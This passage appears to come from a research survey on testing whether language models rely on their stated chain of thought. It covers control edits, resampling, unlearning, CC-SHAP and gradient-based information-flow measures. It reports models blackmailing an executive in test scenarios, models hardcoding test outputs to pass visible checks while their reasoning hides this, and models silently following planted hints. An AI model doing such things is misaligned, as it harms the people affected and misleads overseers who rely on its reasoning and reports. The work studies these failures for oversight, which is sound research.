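Directed edits, such as those of Somov and colleagues, test whether the answer changes in the way the new content implies. A complementary approach holds constant how strange the text looks, so that strangeness cannot explain a difference in results. Researchers have tried such controls mainly on images, internal activations and models not trained to do well on perturbation tests. We can still only infer from the toy model what the controls would show in a model with that training.

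### Subtracting the effect of a control edit

A control edit works like a placebo in a drug trial. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the general logic of testing for an effect in a setting where it should be absent. If researchers find the effect there anyway, they have reason to doubt their original interpretation.

Suppose the baker's question also mentions that the shop opens at 7, and the chain repeats this. The test edit changes "24 rolls" to "28 rolls", and the control edit changes "opens at 7" to "opens at 9". Both replace one number with another that the model can tell is wrong, but the opening time doesn't affect how many rolls are left. Ideally, the two edits also match in length, style, position in the chain and probability under the model.

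In the toy model, a control edit changes no answers on the share $r$ of questions where the model follows its steps. On the rest, it triggers a switch with probability $d$, just as the test edit does. The share of answers that change after a control edit is therefore

$$p = (1 - r)\,d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = c - p.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.6$, $c$ is 0.72 and $p$ is 0.42. On 200 questions, 144 answers change after the test edit and 84 after the control edit. The difference is 60 answers, or 0.30, which matches the estimate from the same model's follow rate. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.06 if every answer that changes after the control edit also changes after the test edit, and about 0.10 if the two sets of changes are unrelated.

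Control edits also make directed edits usable on yes-or-no questions, where every changed answer is the implied one. If $p_I$ is the share of questions on which the control edit happens to produce the answer that the test edit implies, and $f$ is the follow rate, then $r = f - p_I$. This formula works with two options and does not assume that random switches spread evenly over the other answers.

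Control edits are hard to match to the edits they are compared with. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) alters steps by shifting their numbers by at most 3, which hardly affects their length, wording or logic. The same small shift in an irrelevant number would make a good control. For steps without numbers, the paper uses deletion instead, which is harder to match. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tests whether small code models use error reports to repair their programs. Its placebo keeps the report's layout but removes the relevant content, or gives each task the errors from a different task. An experimenter could likewise take altered steps from other questions, although a sentence about trains in the baker's chain would look more out of place than a wrong sum.

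A poor match biases the estimate. If the control edit triggers a switch with probability $d'$ instead of $d$, then

$$c - p = r + (1 - r)(d - d').$$

A model that doesn't rely on its stated reasoning at all would appear to have a reliance of 0.20 if $d = 0.6$ and $d' = 0.4$. If the training reward included the same control edits, the model could also learn to tell them from test edits. To tell well-matched edits apart, it would need to know which sentences bear on the answer, which is part of what reliance requires.

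The estimate can also be too low. A real model might follow its steps on a question and still change its answer after an odd sentence. If control edits change its answer equally often on all questions, then $p = d$ and $r = (c - p)/(1 - p)$, so the counts of 144 and 84 would imply a reliance of 0.52 instead of 0.30. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes three reactions to planted mistakes, one of which is to notice and correct them. A model that does this keeps its answer after both kinds of edit, so its estimate is zero even if it read the steps carefully.

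### Two controls in practice

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a real control edit, though it alters images instead of reasoning. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged whether a sentence fit a picture. In the test edit, an AI image editor removed an object. In the control edit, the same editor processed the same picture with instructions to leave its content alone. These are the results for 500 pictures:

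| | Answers changed by removing an object (%) | Answers changed by the control edit (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers, then explains | 9.4 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Model reasons, then answers | 13.8 | 8.0 | 5.8 |

Without the control, the model would seem to depend more on the missing object when it reasoned first. After the control result is subtracted, the figures with and without reasoning first are the same. More than half of the changes with reasoning first could have come from the editing process or from general instability. Even the 5.8 points may be too high, because filling the hole left by a removed object probably disturbs a picture more than an edit that leaves everything in place.

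The other example alters a model's internal activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had Qwen3-4B solve lookup problems about invented words, then copied in activations from a run in which one step had a different result. When they inserted these activations where the model had stated the step, it gave the answer implied by the new result 76.9% of the time. As a control, they inserted the same activations at a random other position, and the rate fell to 11.3%. They also inserted activations for a word from an unrelated problem. The model gave that word as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so it was not just repeating whatever they inserted.

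The equivalent for written reasoning would be to put the same altered sentence where it plays no part in the argument. This is difficult in a three-sentence chain but feasible in a long one.

### Steps the model could have written itself

Another way to remove strangeness is to let the model write the replacement. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a method for this. For each sentence in a chain, it works as follows:

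1. The model continues the chain 100 times from just after the sentence, and the experimenter records the final answers.
2. The model also continues 100 times from just before the sentence, so it writes a new sentence in that place and a new ending.
3. The experimenter keeps only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. An embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, measures the similarity, and the cutoff is the median similarity between sentences in the data.
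4. The experimenter compares the two sets of answers.

If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with each, the importance of the sentence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical. Suppose the model answers 15 in 90% of runs and 19 in 10% with the original sentence, but answers 15 in 60% and 19 in 40% with its replacements. The sentence's importance is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

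The model wrote every word of these chains, so nothing in them should look damaged. If different sentences still lead to different answers, their content is probably the reason. A model that only reacts to damage would change its answer after hand-made edits but not after its own replacements.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared the two kinds of edit directly. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. They used scenarios in which a model, playing a company's AI assistant, often decides to blackmail an executive or expose a secret. Into its reasoning they inserted sentences that might discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. The table shows the immediate effect on the model's reasoning:

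| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail, no effect (%) | Blackmail, plan changed (%) | Exposure, no effect (%) | Exposure, plan changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Same model, resampled in place | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

The edits differed more in their effect on the final decision. The effects of all three kinds of off-policy edit clustered near zero, while resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, in some cases eliminating the harmful behavior. Macar and colleagues explain that sentences from elsewhere often fit the context badly, so the model ignores or soon overrides them. A resampled sentence can also refer to details of the situation, so part of its larger effect may come from more specific content.

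For these models, then, hand-made edits understated the influence of the reasoning. If a model had learned to react to damaged text, the same edits would overstate it. Both errors are reasons to distrust a score based only on hand-made edits. An experimenter could insert hand-made and resampled sentences with the same meaning, before and after training on perturbation tests, but nobody appears to have run this comparison. If the model has come to rely more on its steps, both kinds of sentence should have a larger effect after training. If it has only learned to react to odd text, only the effect of the hand-made sentences should grow.

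Resampling, like deletion, can give a low score to a sentence the model relies on, because the model may work out the missing content again. Bogdan and colleagues found a related pattern in competition-style math problems. When they cut the chain and forced an immediate answer, sentences that performed calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty mattered more, because an earlier plan may already determine which calculations follow.

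Macar and colleagues partly addressed this by removing an idea repeatedly until it stopped reappearing, then measuring the effect of its absence. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the decision (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Plans were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more.

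The method also needs problems on which the model's output varies between attempts. Bogdan and colleagues tested 1,000 math problems and used 10 that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On an easy problem, the model might never write "28 rolls", and if it did so once in 10,000 attempts, the sentence would be as improbable as an error inserted by hand. The number of runs is another obstacle. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 new continuations at every sentence would take more than 14,000 runs per chain.

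### Holding out whole families of edits

A model trained on one kind of edit may do well on new examples by recognizing that kind of edit. For example, if a model was trained with *LIFT* (2025), testing it on new Wikidata facts would show little about whether it had learned to use its reasoning steps. A stricter test uses entire families of edits that were excluded from training.

There are many kinds of edit to choose from. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) corrupts reasoning chains with math errors, wrong unit conversions, sycophantic remarks, skipped steps and extra steps. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) uses seven interventions in three groups. The benign ones reword the chain or let another model add a step. The neutral ones insert random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph. The adversarial ones add a wrong step, an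 invented mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated chain. A good selection would mix edits that models readily notice, such as irrelevant text, with ones they tend to miss.

Some of the held-out families of edits must leave the right answer unchanged. Otherwise, as with LIFT's extra scores, a model that changes its answer whenever the text looks odd would also seem to generalize well. If training makes a model rely on its stated reasoning, it should increase answer changes only where the edited content implies a new answer.

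Edits that preserve the answer are also not enough on their own. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) studied small models that reason in hidden states instead of words, and edited the facts in 345 questions. At a late point in training, accuracy was 96.81% when the edit preserved the answer and 20.87% when it changed the answer. A model that ignored every edit would get every question right in the first case and every question wrong in the second, so the 96.81% is not evidence of reliance.

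It makes sense to count a question as passed only if the model follows an edit that changes the answer and keeps its answer after an edit that doesn't. If both edits look equally odd, a model that only reacts to damage changes its answer with the same probability $d$ after each. It then passes the first part with probability at most $d$ and the second with probability $1 - d$. If its reactions to the two edits are independent, it passes both with probability at most $d(1 - d)$, which never exceeds 0.25. A model that always follows its steps passes both every time.

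Results from von Recum and colleagues show why the comparison should include the model before training. The researchers used problems that all nine of their reasoning models could solve, altered each model's reasoning chain at one of five points, and let the model continue eight times. In most settings, the models nearly always still reached the correct answer. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy, even though the researchers checked 100 paraphrased chains by hand to confirm that the meaning survived. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait", and the models then wrote shorter chains. Paraphrasing also changed the whole chain up to the point of the edit, while the other edits changed only one step.

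An edit can therefore preserve the meaning of every statement and still change how a model reasons. Answer changes after rewording point to the damage shortcut only if the trained model makes them more often than the original model did. Because models recover well from other edits, mistakes and control edits may both change few answers, which leaves the test little power to detect a difference between them. An edit may also disturb a model's reasoning without changing its answer. In these experiments, irrelevant and adversarial insertions could make the rest of the chain more than three times as long.

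### Testing the effect of strangeness

It's also possible to let strangeness vary and measure its effect. The experimenter makes many edits of different kinds and records three things about each: whether the answer changed, whether the edit implies a new answer ($m = 1$) or not ($m = 0$), and how unusual the edited text is ($u$). A natural choice for $u$ is the increase in surprisal, the measure Cetoli used, which is higher when the model finds the text less probable. If the chance of noticing damage depends on how unusual the text is, the toy model gives

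$$P(\text{answer changes}) = r\,m + (1 - r)\,d(u).$$

The effect of content at a fixed level of strangeness is $r$, and the effect of strangeness at fixed content comes from $d$. Suppose $r = 0.3$, and the model switches with probability 0.2 after an edit that looks ordinary and 0.8 after one that looks strange:

| | Edit looks ordinary | Edit looks strange |
|---|---|---|
| Implies a new answer | 0.44 | 0.86 |
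| Has no bearing on the answer | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The two values in each column differ by 0.30, which is the model's reliance. The two values in each row differ by 0.42, which is the effect of strangeness. An experimenter who compared only strange mistakes with ordinary-looking controls would get a difference of 0.72 and greatly overestimate reliance.

Some evidence suggests that the strangeness of an edit can itself have a large effect. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues replaced all the hidden reasoning states in a model with about 1 billion parameters. The answer changed in 0.39% of cases when they used average values, 1.40% with random noise, and 36.91% with zeros. All three replacements remove what the states encoded about the question, so the missing information cannot explain a difference this large. An experimenter who tried only zeros would have concluded that the model depended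 heavily on its hidden reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) altered from zero to 30% of the tokens in a question. As this share rose, the accuracy of two language models fell steadily from 100% to almost zero. But the alterations were made to the question rather than the chain of thought, and they also removed information, so the decline does not show the effect of strange text alone.

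The main difficulty with edits to a chain of thought is that a planted mistake usually makes the text strange as well as changing its content. Statistical adjustment cannot separate the two effects without enough plausible mistakes and enough strange but irrelevant edits. The perplexity filter in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* helps by excluding the strangest edits, but it also narrows the range over which the effect of strangeness can be measured.

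Surprisal may also miss the cue that the model has learned. A deletion, for instance, leaves no edited sentence to score, and the rise in surprisal appears only in the sentence after the gap. An experimenter would need to include that sentence and calculate surprisal with both the original and the trained model, since training can change the probabilities a model assigns to text. If surprisal has no effect, the model could still be responding to a change of style or another feature that surprisal does not capture.

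### Retraining on damaged inputs

Researchers studying which parts of an input matter to a classifier met this problem earlier, and some tried to solve it by training models on damaged inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the supposedly important pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on what is left, and checks how far accuracy falls.

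Their results show that removing parts of an input without retraining the model can be misleading. An image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on pictures damaged this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained much of the useful information, and most of the original drop came from the input being unfamiliar.

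However, the retrained classifier may use information that the original ignored, so its accuracy measures how well a classifier can do with the remaining pixels, not which pixels the original used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that they were evaluating a different model from the one they had set out to explain, but argued that a fall in accuracy after retraining still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original.

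Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) took this objection further in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They pointed out that a given trained model's confidence undoubtedly drops because someone replaced part of the input. Asking what it would have done if such inputs were familiar means asking about a different model. They instead objected to unfamiliar inputs because a model has learned nothing about them, so its response depends on accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. People who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

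Hase and colleagues recommended training the model on damaged inputs, so that people test the same model they use. For every training text, they added a copy with most of the words hidden and the same correct label. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness, the confidence lost when the highlighted words are removed, fell by up to 24.16 points when they chose the words by random search. They take this as evidence that the models' unfamiliarity with damaged text had inflated the original scores. The training may also have taught the models to manage with fewer words, which would also lower the scores.

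The answer used as the label is crucial when training on damaged chains of thought. Hase and colleagues trained their models to give the same answer after damage, while a perturbation reward favors a different one. A model trained on perturbation tests may already be familiar with edited chains, but that does not help if it has learned to change its answer whenever it sees one. Further training on damaged chains with the original answers could remove that habit, but testing the retrained model would not show whether the first model had it. This training could also teach the model to answer without using its steps.

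Retraining does not prevent people from exploiting the score either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) used simple filters to blur maps of which pixels mattered. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 of 81 with another, apparently because it makes the removed pixels form larger patches. On bird photos with 90% of the pixels removed, a retrained classifier was right 62% of the time if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% if they formed one random block.

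A less drastic remedy is to damage the input more gently. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) does this with soft erasure, which blanks out random parts of each word's internal vector, with more blanked out for more important words. On average, the soft version of comprehensiveness scored a real explanation above a random one 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the version that removes whole words. That is still only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. There is also no obvious way to partly remove a written reasoning step.

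### Predictions for the two pure models

For questions with four options, the table compares a model that always follows its steps ($r = 1$) with one that never does but switches to a random other option 80% of the time when the text looks damaged ($r = 0$, $d = 0.8$). Neither model corrects errors, and the second never treats fluent text as damaged. Except for the directed edit, each number is the predicted share of answers that change.

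| Edit | Model that follows its steps | Model that reacts to damage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistake that implies a new answer | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Directed edit, share giving the implied answer | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Matched control edit | 0 | 0.80 |
| Missing step, or chain cut short | High if the model needs the missing text, otherwise low | 0.80 |
| Step replaced with dots or an irrelevant fact | High if the model needs the missing text, otherwise low | 0.80 |
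| Fluent paraphrase | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy rewording with the same meaning | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fluent correction of a wrong step | 1.00 | 0 |
| Resampled step that implies a new answer | 1.00 | 0 |
| Resampled step that implies the same answer | 0 | 0 |
| Held-out family, visible damage, new answer implied | 1.00 | 0.80 if the reaction is general, 0 if it is specific to the training edits |
| Held-out family, visible damage, same answer implied | 0 | 0.80 if the reaction is general, 0 if it is specific to the training edits |

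## Checks that leave the reasoning text intact

Some checks leave the chain of thought as the model wrote it, so the model cannot be reacting to damaged text. Researchers can erase a step's content from the model's weights, or compare the question words that influence the chain with those that influence the answer. They can also trace whether the answer depends on the chain or directly on the question, or test whether the chain helps an observer predict the model's answer to a different question.

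Sun and colleagues tested the FaithMATE models with unlearning and with CC-SHAP, the word comparison, and both scores usually rose. Nobody appears to have tried the other two checks on models trained on perturbation scores. Any of the four checks can also become a training target.

### Erasing a step from the model's weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that a model can often recover a deleted or corrupted step from what it already knows. They therefore change the weights instead of the text:

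1. The model writes a chain and answers the question, and the researchers split the chain into sentences.
2. They fine-tune the model for five rounds to make the content words of one sentence less likely. A penalty keeps its predictions close to the original model's on four steps from other questions.
3. They ask the question again, this time without any chain of thought, and check whether the answer has changed.
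4. They return to the original weights and repeat the process for the next sentence.

The chain counts as faithful if erasing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

Three controls check that the procedure removes the step without breaking the model. Efficacy is the relative drop in the step's probability. Write $p(s)$ for the original probability of step $s$ and $p^{*}(s)$ for its probability after unlearning. Then

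$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{p(s) - p^{*}(s)}{p(s)}.$$

Across four models and four datasets, it averaged between 19% and 72%. Specificity, the share of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset that stay the same, was between 94.8% and 99.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Those controls look reassuring, but a chain has several steps, and each gives general damage another chance to change the answer. Chains averaged about five steps in one sample. If unlearning changes 2.3% of unrelated answers, five attempts would change about 11% of them by accident, assuming the attempts are independent. The last column of the table applies this calculation to Llama 3 8B:

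| Dataset | Chains that pass unlearning (%) | Chains that pass Adding Mistake (%) | Expected from general damage alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 | 16.2 | 8 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3 | 18.0 | 11 |
| Sports | 29.3 | 29.9 | 9 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 | 32.3 | 20 |

General damage could therefore explain much of the StrategyQA result but not the OpenBookQA result. The true figures may be lower, because the same few fragile questions probably change each time, or higher, because the published specificity is an average over all five rounds, including the early, milder ones.

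Tutek and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.935) between unlearning efficacy and the share of answers that changed, which they interpret as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But more forceful unlearning also does more general damage, so we would expect a correlation even if the chains were unfaithful. They regard the pass rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, since a model may reach the same answer another way or the unlearning may miss its target. But it is a lower bound only if the answers changed because the targeted content was erased.

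The test also does not measure whether the model relies on its chain. It covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain, and the model gives its final answer with no chain to read. A model could therefore pass by deciding on an answer immediately and then writing down the facts behind it. The chain would be faithful in that it names the right facts, but the model would not have used the text to work out its answer. Limiting the test to questions with matching answers can also exclude a lot of data. In one setting in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, this left no chains to test.

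The baker's problem is a poor fit for this test. Sun and colleagues explain that numbers and operators appear in many unrelated calculations, so making "24" less likely does not reliably erase the step and may disrupt other sums. The test is therefore unsuitable for much of the math and code where models most need to write out their reasoning.

A model trained on the unlearning score could raise it by becoming more fragile or by filling its reasoning with words that many of its answers depend on. If one successful step is enough, the model could also raise its score by writing more steps. Sun and colleagues avoided that last incentive by scoring the share of steps that change the answer. To detect general damage, a developer could track specificity throughout training. The developer could also erase steps from unrelated questions as a control and measure how often the answer still changes.

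### Comparing what drives the chain and the answer

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) introduced CC-SHAP in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The method applies SHAP to the question, hiding its words in many combinations to estimate how much each one contributes to an output.

For each token that the model writes, the method scales these contributions so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. It then averages them over all the tokens of the chain, does the same for the answer, and compares the two sets. If $u$ holds the contributions to the answer and $v$ the contributions to the chain,

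$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 if the proportions are identical and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

Suppose only three parts of the baker's question matter: the 4 trays, the 6 rolls on each, and the 9 rolls sold. Their contributions to the answer are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If their contributions to the chain are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is 0.97. If the chain instead depends mostly on the 9 rolls sold, with contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 0.49.

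Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models. On the three tasks in their main results, the average scores for chains of thought ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. The highest came from GPT-2, whose accuracy on that task was no better than guessing. They describe both their measure and the perturbation tests as measures of self-consistency. They consider agreement necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can use the same words for its chain and its answer but process them in unrelated ways.

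In the earlier version of their study, Zaman and Srivastava tried this check on models with edited facts. It ranked the faithful explanation higher in 49% to 60% of pairs on fact-checking, counting and multi-step questions, close to the 50% expected by chance. On analogies it scored 32% with one model and 94% with the other, but the edits often failed on that task.

CC-SHAP leaves the chain intact but damages the question, because it hides words and so leaves gaps in the text. Slack and colleagues used this weakness to hide a biased classifier from SHAP. It could also affect the score of a model that has learned to react to damage. If losing any word of the question disturbed such a model equally, both when it wrote its chain and when it answered, every word would get the same contribution and the score would be close to 1. The gains in FaithMATE are therefore weaker evidence against a general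 reaction to damage than they appear, although a reaction only to damaged reasoning would not raise the score this way.

The score can also improve without any change in how the model reaches its answers. Admoni and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write five explanations for each of its answers to a set of commonsense questions, then measured how well the word rankings for the explanation and the answer agreed. The average correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. The answers were already fixed, so this difference came only from the choice of explanation.

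Training on such a score can teach a model to write explanations that draw on the right words, which might make them more informative but would not make the answer depend on them. The limited transfer in the experiments by Admoni and colleagues suggests that the score is also a narrow training target. The computation required has so far limited its use in training. Parcalabescu and Frank needed about four minutes per example, and Sun and colleagues used CC-SHAP only for evaluation because of the computation involved.

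### Tracing the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask by what path the question influences the answer. In a faithful case, information passes from the question $P$ to the chain $C$ and from there to the answer $A$. In an unfaithful one, it goes straight from $P$ to $A$. They look for three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** another model, $q$, can predict the answer from the chain alone. The measure is the entropy $H_q(A \mid C)$, which is low if $q$ is confident.
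- **Completeness:** the question adds little about the answer once the chain is known.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends on the chain.

They measure completeness and necessity in two ways. One uses attention masks, which stop the answer's tokens from looking at part of the earlier text. The masks give two measures:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(A \mid P, C)\,\big\|\,p(A \mid C)\big], \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(A \mid P, C)\,\big\|\,p(A \mid P)\big].$$

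KL-DE (for "direct effect") is high if hiding the question changes the answer's probabilities, and KL-Nec is high if hiding the chain does.

The other way uses gradients. For each token $t$, they calculate $g_t$, which shows how strongly a tiny change in that token's internal vector would affect the probability of the answer. Grad-DE is the question's share of the total, and Grad-Nec is the chain's share:

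$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}.$$

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues gave two models difficult science questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. A panel of AI judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on entropy and both gradient measures. KL-Nec gave the opposite ranking, so they concluded that it is unreliable on its own. They also found KL-DE unstable when a model is almost certain of its answer, so they rely mainly on the gradient measures.

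This validation is weak because, with only two models, a meaningless measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. KL-Nec's failure is less surprising. Hiding the chain with a mask is effectively a deletion test, so it also penalizes models that can solve the problem again without the chain. Masking also puts the model in an internal state that it never encounters in normal use, which alone may shift its probabilities.

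Masking the question from the answer tokens also leaves one route open. The reasoning tokens have already attended to the question, so their internal states can carry information about a hint that the reasoning text never mentions. Gradient measures capture this route better, because a small change to the question's tokens also changes the internal states of the reasoning that follows.

### Training the answer to go through the chain

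Jia and colleagues also used the idea in training. They kept ordinary reinforcement learning, with its usual responses and rewards, and changed only how each update modifies the model:

- The **update mask** hides the question from the answer's tokens during the update.
- The **gradient mask** lets the answer see the question but does not reinforce that connection.
- **CoT Gradient** lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the change in the weights.
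- **FACT** disturbs the model's internal representation of the question, so that the answer cannot depend on it too closely.

In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, accuracy leveled off near 75%, and the model increasingly followed wrong guesses without mentioning them in its chain of thought. All four methods substantially raised the share of chains containing the guessed number. This is a rough measure of whether the model discloses the guess's influence, because a chain that correctly solves the problem will also contain the number whenever the guess is right.

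In a more convincing check, the researchers changed the guessed number either in the question or in the chain and compared the effects on the answer. As ordinary training went on, changing the question came to affect the answer more than changing the chain. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the chain had about as much effect as changing the question, or more. CoT Gradient also did much better than the other methods on problems with wrong guesses. The check does edit the chain, but comparing two similar edits should partly cancel out any general reaction to strange numbers.

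The second experiment trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair programs, rewarding them when the programs passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by hardcoding the expected outputs. Whatever the training method, the 4-billion-parameter model's repairs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The chains of thought almost never revealed the hardcoding after ordinary training or training with the gradient mask. They revealed it much more often after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, though these methods did not stop the cheating.

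CoT Gradient also helped with hints that were absent from training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it on ordinary math problems followed wrong hints about as often as one with standard training, but its chain reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases. With standard training, that share declined.

In the printed code example, the chains that reveal the trick contain the hardcoded program itself, and the answer repeats it. This is useful to an overseer, but it also shows how a model could satisfy all three properties by copying its answer from the chain. If the baker's chain ends with "so the answer is 15" and the model copies the number, the chain is sufficient, the question adds nothing, and the answer depends on the chain. The earlier steps could still have no effect on the answer. A longer chain could also raise the chain's share of the gradient, because the shares add up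 over tokens. If every token had equal influence, going from 50 chain tokens to 150 after a 50-token question would raise the chain's share from 50% to 75%, ignoring the answer's own tokens.

The gradient measures would be a practical way to re-examine a model trained with LIFT or FaithMATE, since these models are open and the measures require no changes to the text. A model that answers from the question and changes its answer only when the chain is clearly damaged should have a low chain share on intact chains. The result would be harder to interpret if the model reacted gradually to damage, because even tiny changes to the chain might then affect its answer.

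### Predicting the model's answer to another question

Counterfactual Simulation Training, by Hase and Potts, rewards a chain for the information it gives a reader. One version removes a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 19". A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, the chain and the answer, then predicts what the first model answered without the cue. If the chain in the baker example includes "I get 15, but I will defer to the professor", the simulator can correctly predict 15.

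When the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain to say that the cue influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. Training then makes the successful chains more likely and the misleading ones less likely. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator recognized 87% of gpt-oss-120b's cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Rewriting was about five times faster than rewarding good chains alone.

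Hase and Potts ran a control with a simulator that sees the answer but not the chain of thought. This simulator did not improve in the experiments with cues, so the gains there came from the chains. When another model wrote the altered questions, for example replacing "most" with "least", accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets the simulator without the chain improved too, so the model's answers had become easier to predict without its chains becoming more informative.

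Hase and Potts's experiments also show how the reward can distort behavior. Training gives extra weight to chains that correct a mistake the simulator makes when it doesn't see the chain, and these come mostly from cases in which the model followed the cue. Too high a weight can therefore teach the model to follow cues more often so that its chains can disclose their influence. Hase and Potts chose a weight that kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in the larger models. In another test, they put the cue only in the altered question. The model could not know which cue was coming, so it guessed, and its chain sometimes discussed the wrong one.

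A deeper problem is that a chain can predict an answer without producing it. In the rewritten chains, for example, someone added the sentence about the professor after the model had already answered. Such a sentence can be true and very useful to an overseer even if the answer does not depend on it, so high simulation scores would not show whether a model trained on perturbation tests relies on its steps. An experimenter could help settle this by changing "I will defer to the professor" to "I will ignore the professor". If the model still answers 19, its answer did not depend on that sentence, even though the sentence correctly described the professor's influence.
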